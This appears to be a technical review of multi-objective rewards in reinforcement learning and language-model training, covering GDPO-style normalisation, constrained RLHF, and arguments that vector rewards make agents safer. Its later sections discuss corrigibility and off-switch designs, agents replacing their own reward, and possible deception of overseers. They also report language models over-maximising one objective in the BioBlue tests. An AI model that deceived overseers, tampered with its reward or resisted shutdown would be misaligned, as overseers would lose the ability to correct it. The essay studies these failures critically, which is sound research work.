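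Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use a reward of this kind for maths problems. A response earns 1 for being correct, and another 1 for being short, but only if it is also correct:

| Response | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, short | 2 | 2 |

No weighted sum of correctness and length gives the ranking in the last column, because brevity counts only when the response is correct. The last column is still an ordinary scalar reward.

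Other preferences do need more than one number. Suppose a developer wants to maximize the lower of a model's average accuracies in English and Welsh. Each response is in one language, so no score for a single response can express this. Constraints, strict priorities and trade-offs unknown before training are also reasons to keep the scores separate. Separate scores can help even when the developer only wants to maximize their sum, if the algorithm learns more from them than from the total.

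### A reward that reverses its own priority

The freedom to use any function of the scores makes mistakes easy. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific research, and another model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as innovation and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and says that it "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor". The formula pays the number of primary items met if that number is at least four, and otherwise the number of all items met:

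| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that meets three primary items and all the secondary ones gets a reward of 7, while a perfect proposal gets 5. If the first proposal also meets a fourth primary item, its reward drops to 4. A proposal that meets no primary items can get the same reward as one that meets four.

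The reversal affects typical proposals from this model. After revising its proposals in response to feedback, the trained model met an average of 3.2 primary items and about 2.6 secondary items, according to the model that scored the tests. A typical proposal that meets three of each earns a reward of 6, and meeting a fourth primary item would lower the reward to 4. The paper interprets the model's weak results on innovation and length as confirmation that prioritizing the primary items works. If the training code matches the formula, that explanation is doubtful, because the reward counts every item equally when a proposal meets fewer than four primary items.

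A reward of five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have expressed the intended priority between proposals, because four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item. The perfect proposal would score 29, and the one with three primary items would score 19. With so few combinations, a developer can list them all with their rewards before training and check that they are ranked as intended.

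### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The most common training algorithm in this literature is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. A program scores each response and adds up its scores.
3. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage, which is its total minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
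4. It makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely. It also limits how strongly one update can change any token's probability.

Older methods train a second network to predict how well a response will score. GRPO avoids that extra computation by comparing the responses with one another.

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, show what step 3 loses when there are several rewards. Take two pass-or-fail rewards and a group of two responses. In GDPO, their alternative, the algorithm normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

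| Scores of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GRPO, a response that scores higher than the others on one reward gets the same update as a response that scores higher on both. GDPO makes the update twice as large for the response that scores higher on both. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

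Not dividing by the standard deviation would also separate the first two rows. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model must call software tools in a set format. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained with GRPO, but none of its responses had the correct format.

### What GDPO achieved

In the tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, five times with each method. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% on the smaller model and from 39.2% to 40.9% on the larger one. It also raised the share of correctly formatted responses, from 76.3% to 80.7% on the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% on the larger one.

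For maths, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on problems from AIME, a hard American competition:

| Model | Accuracy: original | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
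| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The models became far more concise but lost some accuracy, and they lost less with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO did better on length in all 15 combinations of model and test. On accuracy it did better in 10, worse in 4 and equally well in 1, so Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not for accuracy.

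With both methods, the models learned to give short responses within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell during that time. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being the easier objective, but with GRPO, normalization is also part of the reason. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, and the weight multiplies both, so it cancels. A weight of 0.25 then produces the same advantages as a weight of 1.

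Rewarding brevity only in correct responses removes this problem, because a group of wrong responses then earns no length reward. On AIME, this change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Both gains are larger than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the original length reward. However, the share of responses that exceeded the limit rose to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO.

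Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO had the higher pass rate on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

### What separate normalisation changes

GDPO still adds the rewards up. The advantage of response *j*, before the rescaling over the batch, is

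A_j = Σ_k w_k(r_k,j − mean_k)/std_k

where w_k is the weight on reward *k*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of reward *k* in the group. Dividing by std_k has the same effect as replacing w_k with w_k/std_k. GDPO therefore uses a weighted sum whose exchange rates change from prompt to prompt, according to how much each score happens to vary.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the case for GDPO to scores that vary continuously. They prove that, under GRPO, a response's advantage depends on its scores only through their weighted sum, so different combinations of scores with the same sum get the same advantage. This is appropriate when the weights reflect what the developer wants, because two responses with the same sum are then equally good. But if the weights are arbitrary, there is no reason to preserve the trade-offs they set between scores.

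For pass-or-fail rewards, the effect on the goal itself can be calculated. Suppose the model passes a reward on some prompt with probability *p*. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups GDPO pushes *p* upwards with a strength proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). That is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Apart from the limits on each update, GDPO therefore maximises the sum of these transformed probabilities instead of the sum of the probabilities:

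| Behaviour on a prompt | Sum of probabilities | Sum of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 50% of the time, short 100% | 1.50 | 4.71 |
| Correct 70% of the time, short 90% | 1.60 | 4.48 |

A developer who values the two rewards equally wants the second behaviour, but GDPO favours the first. In effect, GDPO applies an unintended form of SER, with a non-linear utility over the averages for each prompt.

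The same effect appears in a small group. Suppose a model writes 16 responses, of which 8 are correct and 15 are short, and the one long response is correct. Because almost every response is short, the length score has a small standard deviation, and the long response's normalised length score is −3.87. Its normalised correctness score is only 1, so its advantage is −2.87, while a wrong but short response has an advantage of −0.74. GDPO therefore discourages the correct but long response more strongly than a wrong but short one, although the plain sum of the scores is the same for both.

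### Later tests and changes

Two later papers compared GRPO and GDPO again while proposing methods of their own. Their results, in average accuracy, are less favourable to GDPO than the original ones:

| Task | Parameters | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | 3 billion | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 33.8 |
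| | 3 billion | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Coding, Hu and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 |

The second pair of rows comes from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which used a newer version of the same tool-calling test. The paper averages scores over four rounds of testing, which doesn't capture variation between training runs, so the small differences in these rows could be chance.

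He and colleagues argue that a model learns some objectives sooner than others, and that GDPO amplifies the remaining noise in those it has already learned. Their method, SAW, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which is large when passes are rare and close to zero when nearly everything passes. Adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the larger one. An earlier method, which adjusts the weights by comparing the objectives' gradients, gave similar results but increased the time per training step by 159% to 189%, compared with less than 3% for SAW.

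Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation, a drawback that He and colleagues acknowledge. Their correctness score runs from −3 to 3, so they have to shift it up by 3 before dividing by the mean. If the unshifted score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the shifted mean is 4 and the coefficient is 0.25. A format reward that half the responses earn has a coefficient of 1, so it gets four times the weight, partly because the correctness scale starts at −3.

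Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress by how close a reward's average is to its maximum. They multiply the reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where *s* is the fraction of the possible range already reached and γ (not a discount factor here) sets the strength of the effect. On maths problems, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run for each setting. They point out that a reward can be far below its maximum because the model cannot improve it further. If the model cannot solve 40% of the problems, for example, correctness keeps a large weight after the model has learned all it can.

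Hu and colleagues keep GRPO's sum of rewards and change only the divisor. GRPO's divisor comes from the variance of the total reward, which is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the individual rewards, so one reward with a large scale can dominate it. They replace each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. Their method had the best average at every model size in the coding tests, with 51.5% on the largest model. But the numerator still depends on scale, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the advantages ten times larger. The gain over GRPO may therefore partly reflect different update sizes.

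The table applies these methods to the group of 16 responses, assuming that the whole batch has the same proportions and leaving out any final rescaling. Hu and colleagues' method is CorrGRPO, and the row for Wang and colleagues uses γ = 1:

| Method | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.13 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| GDPO | 1.26 | −2.87 | −0.74 |
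| GDPO with SAW | 1.70 | 0.00 | −1.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 1.10 | 0.06 | −0.97 |

The last row needs no new algorithm. A developer who wants correctness to come first can write that priority into the reward, which produces the right order directly. SAW and the method of Wang and colleagues produce that order here only because the model already meets the length limit almost every time.

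*What Broke & Why* (2026) reaches the same recommendation from one team's training logs. None of four GDPO variants with separate reward channels beat a scalar reward that counted the secondary scores only for correct responses. The team concluded that normalising every channel equally dilutes the correctness signal. This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

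The case for normalising rewards separately is stronger when their scales are arbitrary. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, train models without correct answers to check against. One reward measures how many of the model's other responses reach the same answer, and the other measures the model's confidence in its tokens. There is no natural way to convert one into the other. When they combined the two before normalising, confidence dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Separate normalisation helped, but training still broke down around step 240 until they added a penalty on the small share of tokens that caused the collapse.

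Image captions also have scores with no obvious relative weights. Ye and colleagues reward accuracy, coverage of what a reference caption mentions, and good writing. They report that normalising the rewards separately worked better than GRPO. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved on three tests of caption quality. A competing model scored much higher on the test of how well captions help answer questions about the image (82.6 against 75.0), but its captions were more than twice as long, and it scored lower than the untrained model in head-to-head comparisons.

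An earlier paper, *MO-GRPO* (2025), proposed reweighting rewards by their variance because GRPO could improve one objective at the expense of the others. It presents equal influence for every reward as an advantage, since nobody then has to tune the scales by hand. Equal influence may be too little for safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, notes as a limitation of GDPO that safety is only one of five normalised rewards. If one response in a group of ten is unsafe, its normalised safety score is −3. If that response is also one standard deviation above average on each of the other four rewards, its total is +1, and training makes it more likely.

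### Leaving the trade-off open

The methods above settle the trade-off during training. Researchers have also looked for ways to let users choose it afterwards. Most of these start from a common form of training in which the model pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best policy for weights **w** gives response *y* a probability of

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(**w** · **r**(y)/β)

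where π₀ is the starting model and **r**(y) the vector of scores.

In 2023, Ramé and others proposed rewarded soups, in which the developer trains one copy of the model for each reward and the user then averages the copies' parameters in any proportion, without further training. The formula suggests why this can work. If each copy is optimal for its own reward, multiplying the copies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its reward's weight, gives exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

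For example, suppose three possible replies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model finds them equally likely, and β = 0.1. Each specialised copy chooses the third reply only 1.8% of the time, and so does a coin toss between the copies. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling so that they sum to 1 raises this to 58%. Averaging parameters would give the same result if the model stored one adjustable number for each reply. In a real network, averaging parameters only approximates this result, and the approximation depends on the copies having stayed close enough to their common starting point.

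Multi-objective direct preference optimisation, which Zhou and others also proposed in 2023, trains a separate model for each set of weights but makes each training run simpler. Ordinary direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula above gives, for two objectives,

w₁r₁(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − w₂r₂(y) + constant.

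The algorithm substitutes the right-hand side for the first reward and trains the model to predict people's comparisons on that objective. It still needs a reward model for the second objective. A user who wants to weight the objectives differently has to train the model again, whereas with a soup they only have to average the models' parameters again.

A developer can also put the preference into the prompt. In Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, the model trains on responses labelled with their score on each reward, and the user later asks for the scores they want. One model can then serve users with different preferences, but like other conditioned policies, it may not follow the preference it receives.

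### Limiting harm during training

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) treats harmlessness as a constraint. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and the developers train a separate model on each set of judgments. They train the language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. An adjustable penalty enforces the limit, as in other constrained MDPs.

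The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives each cost penalty a single best policy, so a small change in the cost penalty no longer makes the policy jump from one action to the other. In the earlier example with a safe action (reward 1, cost 0) and a risky one (reward 3, cost 1), every mixture tied when the cost penalty was exactly 2 per unit. Suppose the starting model chooses each action half the time and β = 0.1. The best policy then takes the risky action 73% of the time with a cost penalty of 1.9, 50% with 2 and 27% with 2.1.

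A limit on average harm still lets very harmless responses offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a harm score of −1 and the tenth has a score of 9, the average is 0. A developer who wants to limit how often harm occurs can score each harmful response 1 and each harmless one 0, so that the average is the share of harmful responses.

### Learning several objectives from human comparisons

Safe RLHF requires people to judge each objective separately. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask what an algorithm can learn if people see two options and give one overall answer. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each option has a single hidden utility and that a person prefers the first option with probability

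1/(1 + e^(u₂ − u₁)).

Researchers often discard the pairs of options that people cannot decide between, which removes the evidence about how people trade off the objectives. If people answer only when one option is better on every objective, any positive weights fit their answers equally well.

Drago and colleagues therefore allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives every option a vector of utilities. Let δ₁ to δ_d be the differences between the two options on *d* objectives. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

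| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√d × std(δ) + β |

The standard deviation is large when the objectives disagree. The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. With two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts:

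| Differences | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| (4, 0) | 27% | 0% | 10% | 62% |

The first three rows match the behaviour that Drago and colleagues require of any such model. The last row is harder to defend, because the most likely answer is "incomparable" even though the first option is much better on one objective and no worse on the other. The requirements allow this because they cover only differences that grow on every objective at once. With two objectives, a γ below about 0.7 avoids the problem.

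Allowing the fourth answer also makes learning harder. The Bradley–Terry model's loss is convex in the difference in utility, so it has no suboptimal local minima along that difference where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirements has this property when there are two or more objectives. This is because "incomparable" must be likely both when the first option is much faster but less safe and when it is much safer but slower, with "equally good" in between. As a result, their bound on the learning error includes a term that doesn't vanish. The designer must also specify the number of objectives in advance, because finding the smallest number that explains a set of answers is NP-hard.

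## Judging whether separate rewards make an agent safer

Many researchers who favour vector rewards also claim that these rewards make agents safer. Much of their argument is a reply to *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising a single reward can account for intelligence in animals and machines. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

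Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar reward cannot represent every preference, that an agent trained on one adapts slowly when priorities change, and that such an agent is more likely to behave unsafely. These claims need different evidence, and only the last is directly about safety.

### What a single reward can account for

Weighted sums cannot represent some preferences, and no scalar function represents strict priority in general. But Silver and colleagues' main claim is about intelligence, and an agent can be highly capable while pursuing a goal that a weighted sum expresses. Vamplew and colleagues therefore go through the abilities that *Reward is Enough* lists. They accept that a scalar reward can produce learning and imitation, but argue that perception, social intelligence, language and generalisation involve several objectives. For example, an agent must weigh the effort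 of looking more closely against the consequences of a mistake, and a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

These examples show that intelligent agents face trade-offs, which Silver and colleagues don't deny. An agent with a single reward can face them too. For example, if it loses 1 point for each look and 20 for each mistake, it has to decide when to look.

Silver and colleagues are only partly right about risk. Adjusting a reward that depends only on the current step generally can't make an agent cautious, but a reward that depends on the whole run can. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that the agent would receive nothing until the end of the run, which slows learning. A designer can often avoid this by giving the agent the change in utility at each step. Their other objections are stronger. Someone still has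 to track the separate totals, and an agent that receives only the utility of each run can't optimise the utility of its average totals across runs (SER).

The best reply to Vamplew and colleagues is that an agent trained on one reward could develop several objectives by itself. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it produced animals that feel hunger and thirst. An agent might similarly create internal rewards for events that usually precede its external reward. In their 2023 conference paper, Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility but answer that the agent would still need a way to decide between several values, so building in that mechanism is more practical. They also expect designers to find it easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything.

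This answer is about engineering and does not prove the claim about intelligence. It is more persuasive about safety, because designers would not have chosen the objectives that such an agent invented and might not be able to read them easily.

### Adapting when priorities change

An agent trained on a weighted total of its rewards learns how good its actions are under those weights. If people come to care more about animal welfare, it has to learn again, and until it does, it behaves badly by the new standard. An agent that has learned policies for many weights can switch at once to one that suits the new weights.

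Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a model of its environment could keep that model when the reward changes, but say it would need many observations of the new reward. That is true if the agent has to learn the new reward from experience, but if the designer supplies the formula, the agent can plan with it immediately. A policy that takes the weights as an input can also be trained on the weighted total alone, although calculating that total requires the separate reward components.

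Separate records therefore help with adaptation even when the agent never sees them, but only if the change is to the balance between objectives that already have a reward component.

### Whether a vector is safer than a complicated scalar

Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Both agents are dangerous because their objectives omit nearly everything people care about. Giving an agent separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips would not make it safer, but including a large enough penalty for harming people in a single reward might.

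A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum review by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, similarly objected that an agent that applies a function S to its vector of values V is arguably doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). One of the reviewers replied that their agents learn each value separately and combine them only when choosing an action. The commenter saw advantages in this, because people can inspect the vector and change the function while the agent is running.

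Vamplew and colleagues propose using separate rewards to review accidents. A reviewer could check whether the agent underestimated a risk or estimated it correctly but gave it too little weight. The first error calls for more training and the second for a different utility function. In their review-and-adjust cycle, the agent learns policies for many utility functions and selects one, and an overseer then reviews the outcome. They also propose that an agent unsure which trade-off people want should ask them or shut down safely.

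Separate estimates for each objective would make some failures easier to diagnose and correct, provided that the estimates are accurate and the agent responds to changes in its weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that agents don't always respond as intended. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers. Smith and colleagues add that more objectives could make behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent might raise its overall score by switching off an objective that conflicts with the others.

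### What animals suggest

If intelligence requires separate rewards, animals should show signs of them. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals pursue food, water and company, and that even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. Some brain regions may compare different goods on a common scale, but the relative values change, as when hunger makes food more valuable.

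A single reward can trade one goal against another at a rate that changes with circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticise scalar reward but accept that a fixed formula can combine an animal's drives. Suppose the formula adds the square of the food shortage to the square of the water shortage, and the reward is the reduction in that total. An animal that lacks 4 units of food and 1 of water gets a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 for a unit of food and 1 for a unit of water. If it instead lacks 1 unit of food and 4 of water, it gets 1 for the food and 7 for the water.

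Hamidi and Deacon treat each drive as a requirement to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise, because an animal dies if its temperature or salt level moves too far from normal. In their example, an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. This is a constrained MDP, so the best policy may involve choosing at random when to forage, and no scalar reward makes such a policy the only optimum.

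But a lethal limit doesn't imply a fixed risk budget, because the limit applies within a single animal's life and the budget applies to an average over many possible lives. A reward that stops at death already accounts for the limit. The argument is incomplete without evidence that animals keep to such a budget instead of trading food against danger.

Hamidi and Deacon also cite findings that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" did better than single-reward agents in complex, changing environments. These findings suggest that separate signals can help an agent learn, but they may help even when the goal is the sum of those signals. The findings are also weak evidence about safety, since people have many drives and can still be dangerous.

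### Experiments with low-impact agents

A low-impact agent has one reward for its task and another that penalises side effects. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew and others, 2021) tests such agents and compares several non-linear ways of choosing actions. One agent prioritises low impact up to a threshold and then maximises task reward.

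*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reused four of the tasks. In two of them, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one if it carries two at once. The dropped bottle breaks in one version, and the agent can pick it up again in the other. In Doors, the agent can take a short route through doors, which it should close behind it. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner. A score that the agent never receives subtracts points for lasting side effects.

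Smith and colleagues apply this function to each objective's value and add the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Losses therefore count for much more than gains. The outcome (10, −1) scores 0.68, slightly less than the 0.69 for (1, 0), and (10, −3) scores −16.7. This approach is called a soft maximin because it gives most weight to the worst objective without ignoring the others.

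The table gives the average hidden score during 5,000 training episodes, over 100 repetitions. The last column comes from their tests with rescaled rewards:

| Task | Threshold | Soft maximin | Equal weights | Weight of 100 on impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
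| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that soft maximin beat the threshold agent on three tasks. Soft maximin did much worse on Sokoban, although multiplying the impact reward by 10 raised its score there to 10.92. The threshold agent performed optimally on all four tasks after training.

The last column matters more for the safety argument because it shows that a weighted sum with a weight of 100 on impact did at least as well as the threshold agent on every task. Equal weights fail on Doors because leaving the doors open saves two moves, worth 2 points, but incurs an impact penalty of only 1 point. Any weight above 2 makes closing them the better choice. These tasks therefore show that side effects need a large enough penalty, but give little evidence that the penalty has to remain a separate reward.

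Finding the right weight may still be hard. Vamplew and colleagues report that, on some problems, single-objective agents took much longer to tune to behave safely. On Sokoban, a weight of 10 was still too small. But the non-linear methods also depended on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the impact reward by 10 lowered the threshold agent's Sokoban score from 10.76 to −14.95.

### An agent that accepts correction

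An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five utilities, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In the paper's basic game, the agent can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off.

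Nayebi calls his combination of utilities lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet his conditions. Acting without approval changes the first utility, which has a weight of 7, from 1 to −1 and so lowers the sum by 14. The agent could gain at most 8 from honesty, 3 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, a total of 13, so it always waits for approval. A single reward could express the same priorities.

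The second utility doesn't affect this calculation because it is always 0. Nayebi defines a shutdown state as any state that follows a person's "off" reply, so the switch counts as working even if pressing it has no effect.

Nayebi argues for separate utilities by proving that no single reward makes an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutdown gives no reward, catastrophes give a positive reward, and the agent can permanently replace its reward with a larger constant. His theorems about the five utilities don't include the option of replacing the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the utilities. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) had already designed a safety layer that makes a utility-maximising agent accept correction, and proved this for a large set of non-hostile environments.

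For utilities that the agent has to learn, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure in a single round by a constant times the combined error. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so a combined error of 0.01 limits the failure rate to about 2.3%. However, the bound uses the largest error over all possible histories, whereas training usually controls the average error. An agent that maximises a learned utility may also seek out the cases where the estimate is too high.

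The theorem for many rounds has a more serious limitation. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one round. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight, α₄, while M is larger than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition therefore implies

α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ),

which is true only if γ is below 1/9. Designers usually set γ to at least 0.9, and larger weights don't help because both sides grow together.

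Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, so even a corrigible agent may not benefit people. His guarantee of benefit in a single round assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever that is the better option. He also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

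### Language models with several bounded goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can balance objectives when they see a separate reward for each. In one task, a model must keep two quantities near their targets. Each quantity changes at random by between −5 and 3 per step, so adding about one unit per step keeps it steady. The model earns 1 point for each unit it adds, but loses 110 points at every step when a quantity is 11 units above its target. A model that keeps adding more than it needs therefore lowers its own total reward.

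Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 steps on every task. Some runs succeeded throughout. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to maximise one quantity without limit, neglect an objective or repeat its earlier actions. The models could wait for an excess to wear off when managing one quantity, but had trouble doing so with two, even though the two were independent.

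These results show that displaying the rewards separately doesn't ensure that a model balances them. No model received a total reward for comparison, so the results don't show whether separate rewards are better or worse. The models also weren't trained on these rewards, and both are small models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What separate rewards leave unsolved

A separate component can still measure the wrong thing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that some penalties for side effects give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes others make. A household robot with such a penalty might stop people from eating their dinner. Krakovna and colleagues trace these incentives to the designer's choice of a state for comparison and of a way to measure departures from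 it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) finds that important problems with such choices remain unsolved.

Smith and colleagues suggest that several imperfect measures could compensate for one another's faults, but did not test this. The approach would work only if the measures had different faults. User ratings and complaint counts, for example, both miss harm that users never notice.

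A set of rewards also cannot protect something that nobody listed. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory, where the system recognises it as an animal and weighs its safety against production. Without a reward for animal safety, the system would treat the parrot as another obstacle, whatever weights were chosen. A general penalty for side effects could protect some of the things left off the list. The low-impact experiments are an easy test of this, because the impact rewards tracked the same bottles, box and doors that the hidden score penalised.

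People also disagree about which objectives should come first. Vamplew and colleagues note that moral values differ between cultures and political parties, and that the engineers who build a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers. They want people other than the engineers to set the priorities, with the agent explaining the trade-offs. But passengers and pedestrians can agree on how much a faster trip raises the risk of a collision and still disagree about whether to accept it. Adjustable weights make it more important to settle who sets them, because if a regulator can raise the priority of pedestrian safety, an owner could also lower it.
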